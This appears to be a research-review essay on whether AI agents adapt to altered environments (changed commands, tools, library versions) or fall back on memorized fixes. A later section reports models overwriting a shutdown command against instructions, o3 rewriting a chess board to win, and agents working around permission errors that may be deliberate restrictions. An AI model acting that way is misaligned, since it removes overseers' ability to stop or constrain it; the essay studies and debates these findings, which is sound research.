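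Training on unexpected replies nearly eliminated the performance loss when a reply redirected the agent, but did almost nothing for reversed order. Training on impossible tasks taught the agent to refuse them and helped much less elsewhere. Lv and colleagues say that no pattern from the test appeared in training. But they give redirection to another tool as an example of the unexpected replies used in training, so the improvement on redirection is weak evidence that the agent can cope with something new.

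Training with the third disturbance, reworded tools, did transfer to tests that don't involve rewording. It improved results by 35.5 points when a familiar tool was forbidden and by 17.4 points when the order was reversed. This is probably because rewording forces a model to read the tool descriptions, which state what has changed in both tests. A model couldn't learn about an undisclosed change to a Linux system this way, because no description would mention it.

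How well training carries over to other kinds of changes also depends on the model. Tajdini and colleagues trained two models with tool lists that were shuffled and padded with inferior copies of each tool. On new tasks with the same kind of change, Qwen2.5-3B scored 19.1 points higher than it did with ordinary reinforcement learning, but on other kinds, such as typing errors and cheaper alternative tools, it scored an average of only 4.7 points higher. For the newer Qwen3.5-4B, the gains were 7.7 points on the same kind of change and 6.3 on the others.

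Careless variation in training can also teach an agent a new shortcut. When Tajdini and colleagues added just one near-duplicate tool during training, Qwen2.5-3B came to rely on the order in which the tools were listed. When asked to prefer the cheaper of two equivalent tools, it chose correctly 70.8% of the time if the cheaper one came first and 16.5% of the time if the costlier one came first.

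### What a held-out kind of change would look like

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 16 types of disturbance to requests, tool lists and tool descriptions. They then tested it on errors that occur when a tool runs, such as timeouts, a category they had left out of training entirely. The model recovered about 27% of the accuracy that a model trained on clean data lost because of these errors.

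This is the right way to divide training from testing, but the test rewards retrying rather than adapting to changed software. It interrupts the agent's first call with a temporary error and gives full credit if the agent then calls the correct tool. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to more persistent retrying. An agent with that habit would keep restarting SSH on Ubuntu 24.04.

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained models with tools that randomly failed or returned incomplete or misleading results, and with simulated users who were vaguer and less consistent. They increased the noise whenever a model's success rate with noise came within 5 points of its rate without noise. On a noisy benchmark of service tasks, Qwen3-8B averaged 25.9% over six areas after this training, compared with 22.1% after the same kind of reinforcement learning without noise.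 A similar caution applies here, because coping with a tool that sometimes fails is useful but differs from giving up a method that will never work again.

For terminal agents, a held-out change should differ from the training changes in its cause, the evidence it leaves and the fix it needs. Withholding one of AGNI's four dimensions from training would not guarantee this, because the dimensions overlap. Singh and colleagues also sort their test tasks by the mechanism behind each change. They could label the training tasks the same way and leave whole mechanisms out of training. A model other than GPT-5.5, or a person, should design the test changes, because GPT-5.5 may repeat similar tricks across different mechanisms.

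If an agent has trained on many tasks in which a startup option or environment variable points a program to a different configuration file, the SSH task with `SSHD_OPTS` is a familiar kind of change, even if the agent has never seen it with SSH. A better test would leave the configuration alone and replace the `service` command with a script that reports a successful restart without restarting anything. The agent would find the settings correct and would have to notice that the server process was older than the reported restart. This would be a new kind of change only if no training task had replaced a command, so the test wouldn't suit an agent trained on tasks like the one with the blocked `nohup`.

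The researchers would also need to train a second agent for comparison, using the same number of altered tasks but including the withheld kind of change. Suppose agents score 10% on that kind after ordinary training, 22% after training on other kinds, and 30% after training that includes it. Then 12 of the 20 points gained would reflect something more general than practice with that kind of change, and the other 8 would come from having seen it before.

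## What do failure and success in an altered environment show about recall and reasoning?

An agent may fail in an altered environment because it relied on a memorized fix, but there are other possible reasons. For example, the task may have become harder, or the agent may have had too little evidence of the change. Researchers can test most of these explanations by running one more version of the task.

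### The altered task may be harder

Wu and colleagues tried to make the default and changed versions of each task equally hard, but they list cases in their limitations section where they may have failed. Base 11 has one more digit to keep track of than base 10, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. In another task, a model has to name a given note of a famous melody in an unusual key. A model that has learned the melody as a pattern can do this in one step, but a model that has learned it only in its usual key has to recall the note and then convert it. The second method is harder, but needing it may itself be a sign of overfitting to the usual key, so difficulty and recall are not always separate explanations for failure.

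Altered terminal tasks often take more steps than the originals, but a rough calculation suggests that the extra steps explain only a small part of the drop in pass rate. The average model passed 84.1% of its attempts at the original Endless Terminals tasks. If every task took ten steps, all equally likely to go wrong, each step would succeed about 98.3% of the time. Adding two such steps would lower the pass rate to 81.2%, a loss of 3 points, while the actual loss was 30.7 points.

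Extra length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but finding a hidden setting may be much harder than an ordinary step. Researchers could separate finding a fix from carrying it out by adding a version whose instruction states both the change and the fix. Any remaining loss would come from carrying out the longer solution. AGNI's disclosed version doesn't separate the two, because its note leaves out the fix.

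### The agent may have missed the evidence or misunderstood it

In AGNI's altered environments, models used the changed part of the system in over 90% of attempts, but an agent can use that part without seeing that it has changed. For example, it can build a misconfigured web service without launching it, and so never see the error. Singh and colleagues therefore label "interacted" and "observed" as separate stages.

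A fair control would show the evidence in a random half of attempts, for example by having the harness print the open ports after every restart. Counting only the attempts in which the evidence appeared would overrepresent careful agents, because they run more checks. If scores rose nearly to their original level with the evidence shown, the main problem was missing evidence. If they hardly moved, the agents had trouble using what they saw.

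Agents can come across useful information and still benefit surprisingly little from it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* added complete solutions to the environment in three benchmarks, and gpt-oss-120b came across them in most runs on each. The added solutions raised its score from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, but only from 40.5% to 43.1% on AppWorld and from 45.9% to 46.9% on SWE-bench Verified.

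An agent may also see the evidence but misunderstand it, and a comprehension check tests for this. Wu and colleagues built one such check into a drawing task. They asked GPT-4 to write code that draws an object upside down or on its side, and to include a straight line at the top of the picture before it is turned. A line in the right place shows that the model understood how to turn the picture. In the examples they examined, GPT-4 placed the line correctly but often drew the object the usual way up. Since it followed the instruction for the line, it is hard to argue that it had missed the instruction.

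A terminal task could include a similar check, such as asking the agent which file the SSH server reads. The question should come after the attempt, because asking it at the start would give the agent a hint. If an agent fails the task but answers correctly, it understood the change, though perhaps too late to use it.

### Keeping to the default may have been reasonable

Chance can explain a first failure, and sometimes a second, so repeating the usual fix is evidence of a habit only once a reasonable agent would have switched. Researchers also need to know how the agent behaves when nothing changes. When group C became the only working group in Ye's test, GPT-5.5 sent 25% of its lookup calls to C. In the control, where group B kept working, it sent only 52% of its calls to B, so much of its apparent failure to switch was its normal tendency to try several groups.

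Another control would be to warn the agent in the prompt that some software on the machine may behave unusually, without saying which. If the warning restored most of the lost performance, it would show that the agents could diagnose the fault but had seen no reason to look for one. That is a different weakness from being unable to give up a familiar method.

### The environment may have looked like a test

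If a model infers that it is probably being tested, its behavior may change in ways that are hard to predict. It might treat a blocked command as a deliberate restriction and stop, or as a puzzle and look harder for a workaround.

Ye searched the models' written reasoning for words about benchmarks, experiments and artificial settings. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never explicitly referred to a test in 35,095 pieces of reasoning. MiMo-V2.5 did so in 37 of 44,240 pieces, all from 8 of its 273 episodes. Remarks that the tools seemed simulated were also rare, at 0.01% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.31% for MiMo-V2.5.

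This makes suspicion an unlikely explanation for those two models' results. But Ye gives no counts for GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and a word search misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down. Ye's meeting-scheduling tools were also designed to look ordinary, while a Linux machine with a script that blocks one command may look stranger.

An altered environment could cause an adaptation gap by looking more artificial than the original, which may make the agent more suspicious that it is being tested. Knowing about the test can't by itself explain the gap if the agent knows in both versions, and at least one Terminal-Bench prompt mentions a grade. To test whether suspicion matters, researchers could put the same fault on a bare machine and on one with user files, old logs and a history of earlier work. If it does, the two scores should differ.

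### Errors that would have been right before the change

The kind of mistake an agent makes is often more useful for detecting recall than the number of mistakes. In base 9, 35 + 46 is 82. Answering 81 or 72 lowers a model's score by the same amount, but 81 is the base-10 sum and suggests that the model went back to base 10, while a model that answers 72 has probably forgotten to carry.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model that mistakenly works in base 10 answers 81 in 90% of cases, while a model making random errors does so in 5%. An answer of 81 is then 18 times as likely from the first model as from the second. A few such answers would be strong evidence that a model is working in base 10, whereas an accuracy of 23% could come from either model.

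The drawing task produced both kinds of error. GPT-4 should have turned a house and a penguin but drew them upright, which would have been right under default conditions. Its cake and unicorn were harder to recognize than its default versions, which suggests that the change made the task harder. GPT-3.5 wrote valid code for 99% of its drawings under default conditions, but for between 62% and 75% when it had to turn the object. Invalid code would have been wrong under any conditions, so that drop is poor evidence of recall.

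Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in logic problems, where the model has to decide whether a conclusion follows from the premises. All the models did better when the correct answer matched their belief about whether the conclusion was true. This suggests that they were partly answering from prior knowledge of the world and ignoring the premises.

Researchers could test whether a terminal agent's failure is related to the change by running the commands from the failed attempt in the original environment. If they pass there, the agent did what would have been right before the change. If an agent types 2323 instead of 2233 as the SSH port, its commands fail in both environments, so the mistake has nothing to do with the change.

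This replay would not prove that the agent was recalling a fix from training. The agent might have had good reason to trust the default, or have copied a command that had worked earlier in the same attempt. Replay is also less informative when the agent noticed the problem and tried many fixes before giving up. It is most useful when the agent reported success without noticing anything wrong.

Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* that answers alone often don't reveal that a model is relying on outdated beliefs. They instead measure how the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally before it answers, shift when the question moves to a different setting. In their experiments, this measure ranked a case of outdated belief above a sound one between 76.2% and 96.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method could catch an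 agent that gives the right answer for the wrong reason, but it requires access to the model's internals. Tran and colleagues also define an outdated belief by how badly it performs on the new task, so the method is still judged against behavior.

### Crossing familiar and invented names with usual and unusual behavior

Renaming a command and redefining it test different things, and a design that combines them can separate the effects of recall from those of difficulty. Suppose an agent must alphabetize a list of names on a machine with one sorting command. The command is called either `sort` or `zq`, and it sorts either from A to Z, as usual, or from Z to A. The agent always gets the description "sorts the lines of a file", and `-r` always reverses the order. The table gives invented pass rates for two agents.

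| Command | Agent that relies on recall | Agent that works from the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| `sort`, A to Z | 95% | 95% |
| `zq`, A to Z | 90% | 90% |
| `sort`, Z to A | 45% | 80% |
| `zq`, Z to A | 75% | 75% |

Both agents lose 15 points when `zq` sorts in the unusual order. That loss measures how hard it is to notice the order and correct it when no familiar name is involved. The agent that relies on recall loses 50 points when `sort` does the same thing, because it expects `sort` to behave as usual. Subtracting one loss from the other gives the part due to the familiar name:

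interference = (sort usual − sort unusual) − (zq usual − zq unusual)

For the first agent this is (95 − 45) − (90 − 75) = 35 points, and for the second it is (95 − 80) − (90 − 75) = 0. An agent whose habits are tied to exact names, as AgentLM's were on WebShop, would also do badly whenever the command was called `zq`.

The calculation may underestimate interference, because the word "sorts" already suggests A to Z and recall may therefore lower the score for `zq` too. Some interference is also reasonable before the agent has seen the output, since a familiar name is usually good evidence of how a command behaves, while an unfamiliar one gives any sensible agent a reason to check. A better measure would count only what the agent does after it has displayed the list in the wrong order. The agent could also sort the list in Python, so researchers would have to remove Python or record which attempts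 used the command. With 100 independent attempts in each cell, the margin of error for the first agent would be about 15 points.

Published experiments cover parts of this design. Gu and colleagues tested both familiar and new names while keeping the usual behavior, and Singh and colleagues changed the behavior but kept the familiar names. It is unclear whether anyone has tested all four combinations of names and behavior with shell commands.

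The WebShop experiments by Tajdini and colleagues come close to testing all four cases. AgentLM-7B scored 78.9 with the original action names, 75.7 with meaningless invented names, and zero when each action had a name that suggested the other. Swapping two invented names doesn't create a separate fourth case, because it makes no difference which meaningless name belongs to which action. The score of 75.7 can therefore stand for both cases with invented names, and the interference is about 79 points. This very large effect comes from an older model trained on a narrow set of recordings, and current models may be much less affected.

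### Do people make the same mistakes?

People also persist with methods that have stopped working. Ye cites Abraham Luchins's 1942 study of the Einstellung effect, the tendency to keep using a practised solution when a better one is available. In his best-known problems, people measure out water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, they can get 100 by filling the largest jar, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. After several problems with the same solution, many people use it again to get 20 from jars of 23, 49 and 3, although 23 − 3 is simpler.

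Luchins also included a problem on which the practised method fails. The jars hold 28, 76 and 3, and the target is 25. The practised method gives 42, but a single subtraction, 28 − 3, gives the answer. Some people who had practised the method couldn't solve the problem. The problem is much like an altered environment, except that the habit came from a few minutes of practice.

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test distinguishes two ways people fail after a rule changes. They may keep sorting by the old rule, or they may find the new one but not keep using it. The same distinction would be useful for agents, since only the first error suggests that an agent is persisting with a familiar method.

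These studies show that persistence is not unique to language models, but they don't provide a human score to compare with an agent's adaptation gap. Wu and colleagues expected that people would adapt if they had enough time, but did not test this. RoTBench tested people, but its renamed tools still worked as before. Some users got stuck on Ubuntu's SSH change, but those who solved the problem quickly had less reason to post, so we can't tell from the thread how common this was.

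A useful comparison would give experienced administrators both versions of the same tasks and record how long they took as well as whether they succeeded. Someone who finishes both but needs ten more minutes for the altered one has an adaptation gap of zero by pass@1, even though the change made the task harder. Speed also matters for agents because AGNI limits them to 32 turns, and an agent that needs more turns counts as a failure.

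If administrators lost 20 points on the altered tasks, a similar loss for an agent would not suggest that it depends unusually on recall. It would not show that the agent reasons well either, because people and agents could both be relying on habit. Wu and colleagues consider human behavior largely irrelevant because they think a model should have general abilities whether or not people do.

### What success rules out

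If researchers have confirmed that every common version of the usual fix fails in an altered task, an agent that passes can't have relied on that fix alone, but it may have used another memorized one. Wu and colleagues warn that they can't know how rare their changed conditions were in training, so their tests may overestimate a model's ability to handle new conditions. AGNI's environments have the same problem. They use real, publicly documented features such as TAR_OPTIONS and rerere, so an agent may have read about the exact fault being tested.

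More general troubleshooting habits can also come from text. Many forum replies tell people to read the log, check which process is using the port or print the environment variables. An agent that follows these steps in order may find a fault that no post describes. Whether this is recall or reasoning depends partly on definition, because the routine comes from training but the agent still has to interpret results it couldn't have memorized. The range of faults the agent can handle matters more than the label to someone deciding whether to use it.

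An agent may also succeed by trying one thing after another. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a position paper, claims that current agents explore by varying what they sample from a fixed distribution, without using the results to update a model of the environment. If each new attempt at a fix had a 15% chance of working, such an agent would succeed within ten attempts about 80% of the time, without learning anything from its failures.

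*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar case from ape research as a warning for AI research. In the 1970s, a chimpanzee called Nim produced a sequence of 16 signs asking for an orange. The sequence mostly repeated "give", "orange", "me" and "eat", though it could have looked like a long sentence. The psychologist Herbert Terrace proposed the simpler explanation that Nim had learned to keep signing until he got what he wanted.

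GPT-5.5 passed more often when it found the cause of the problem before changing its method, which is some evidence against blind trial and error. But it still passed 68% of the attempts in which it changed its method without finding the cause.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* requires a curious agent to keep its model of the environment throughout an episode and use it to choose actions. A second task would test this better than a single success. After an agent has built a correct archive despite TAR_OPTIONS, researchers could give it a task that needs a different command affected by the same setting, such as predicting the names `tar` will store when it adds a file to an existing archive. If they only asked for a second archive with different files, an agent that understood the cause should turn the setting off immediately, but one that stumbled on a fix might also succeed by repeating it.

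### Does a workaround show that an agent has a goal?

Philosophers and psychologists have long treated reaching the same result by different routes as a sign of a goal. In 1890, William James contrasted iron filings, which stay pressed against a card that separates them from a magnet, with Romeo, who finds a way around a wall to reach Juliet. By this standard, an agent that starts a server without `nohup` after the usual command fails is pursuing a goal, in the limited sense that it adjusts its actions to bring about a particular result.

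The dispute is over what else this behavior shows. Some AI safety researchers have taken it as a sign that models pursue goals of their own, sometimes against people's wishes. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, models worked through a series of maths problems and partway through received an instruction to shut down. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when their instructions explicitly forbade this. In another, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of its games against a strong chess program.

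Summerfield and colleagues accept that the chess result for o3 is well supported, but object to how researchers often interpret such findings. A model told both to finish the problems and to shut down has conflicting instructions and may waver between them. They suggest testing this with a harmless conflict, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert and also telling it that another is better. If models waver just as often over desserts, the shutdown result is weak evidence of a desire to keep running. They also want researchers to state what they would expect to see from a model with no hidden goal, and to measure how often a behavior occurs instead of relying on striking examples.

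Summerfield and colleagues also list several reasons to take the more worrying interpretation seriously. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue something its developers didn't intend if the reward is poorly specified. Agents already set intermediate goals without being told to, such as downloading a library they need for a coding problem. Training text also contains many examples of people deceiving others and seeking power, which a model could imitate.

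Their paper also answers objections that they expect from other researchers. One is that the possible harm is serious enough to justify acting on weaker evidence. They reply that letting the stakes affect how one judges the evidence leads to confirmation bias and damages the field's credibility. This is a reasonable rule for deciding what is true, but a developer may still have good reason to take precautions before the evidence is conclusive. Another objection is that a model capable of scheming is dangerous whether or not it tends to scheme. They agree that this is a risk, but consider it one of a different order, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do.

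Instruction following is enough to explain why the agent worked around the blocked `nohup`. The instruction was to start a server, and starting it another way satisfies that instruction. Training may also have rewarded the agent for finishing tasks. The result doesn't require the agent to have a goal that it would keep if its instructions changed.

To look for such a goal, researchers would have to change the instructions and leave the obstacle in place. For example, they could tell the agent to stop and report any permission error. If the agent usually stops when told to, but otherwise finds a way around the block, it is probably following instructions. If it regularly continues despite a clear instruction to stop, and nothing else in the prompt urges it to finish, there must be another explanation. It could have a strong habit of finishing tasks, which would be a practical problem even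 if it had no such goal.

AGNI's scores don't distinguish between repairing an accidental fault and getting around a restriction, because an agent gets the same credit for both. On a real machine, "Operation not permitted" may mean that an administrator has forbidden the action. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can complete a task while causing harm or breaking rules, and they suggest future environments that test whether agents respect access boundaries.

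### Designed changes and real ones

Real software updates let us check whether designed changes give a misleading picture. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 Python problems based on documented changes in 26 libraries, using releases from 2014 to 2023. Each prompt states which version to use, and the tests run with that version installed. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved about half of the problems when answering directly. Newer models may do considerably better.

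In one problem, a model had to draw a chart with version 0.13.0 of Seaborn, a plotting library, and set how strongly the chart smooths the data. GPT-4o-mini wrote `bw=1.5`, the usual way in earlier versions, but version 0.13.0 replaces that argument with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. This kind of error points to recall because the code would have been right before the change.

Misra and colleagues deliberately chose versions mostly from before the models' training data ended. The models had probably seen both the old and new conventions and had to pick the one that matched the prompt. A model can therefore succeed by recalling the right version, without any reasoning. The results also don't measure an adaptation gap, because they include no scores for the same tasks under each library's most familiar version.

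The kinds of change also differ from those in designed tests. Changes to arguments or attributes were the most common, and changes to a function's behavior were the least common. Models did best on the behavior changes, solving 55–65% of those problems on the first try, compared with 25–50% of the problems involving new features. This doesn't fit the idea that redefinition is always the hardest kind of change. But the test included few behavior changes, and models may have failed with new features because they had seen them too rarely, not because an older habit interfered.

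When GPT-4.1-mini saw the error from a simple visible test and could try again, its success on the main, hidden tests rose from 44.2% to 68.0%. Its success on the visible tests rose more, from 50.0% to 79.3%, so some of its corrections fixed the reported error without solving the whole problem. An error message that identifies the incorrect argument can also prompt a model to recall the newer one, so improvement after feedback is not clear evidence that the model diagnosed the problem.

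Access to relevant documentation helped less. It raised GPT-4.1's score from 48.5% to 58.5%, and even the best model with this help solved fewer than 60% of the problems. Models of that period therefore still had difficulty when they were told the version and given the documentation.

GitChameleon 2.0 uses software changes that really happened, but the models may have memorized how to handle them. AGNI's combinations of task and fault are more likely to be new to the models, but a language model designed them and rated how realistic they were. Singh and colleagues say their results don't establish how agents would cope with several changes at once or with very long tasks, both of which are common when a company upgrades its software.

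A library release that comes out after a model's training data ends would give researchers a real change that the model can't have memorized. They could install the release without telling the agent and compare its results with those it gets on the previous version. They would have to keep switching to newer releases, because later models' training data will cover the old ones.
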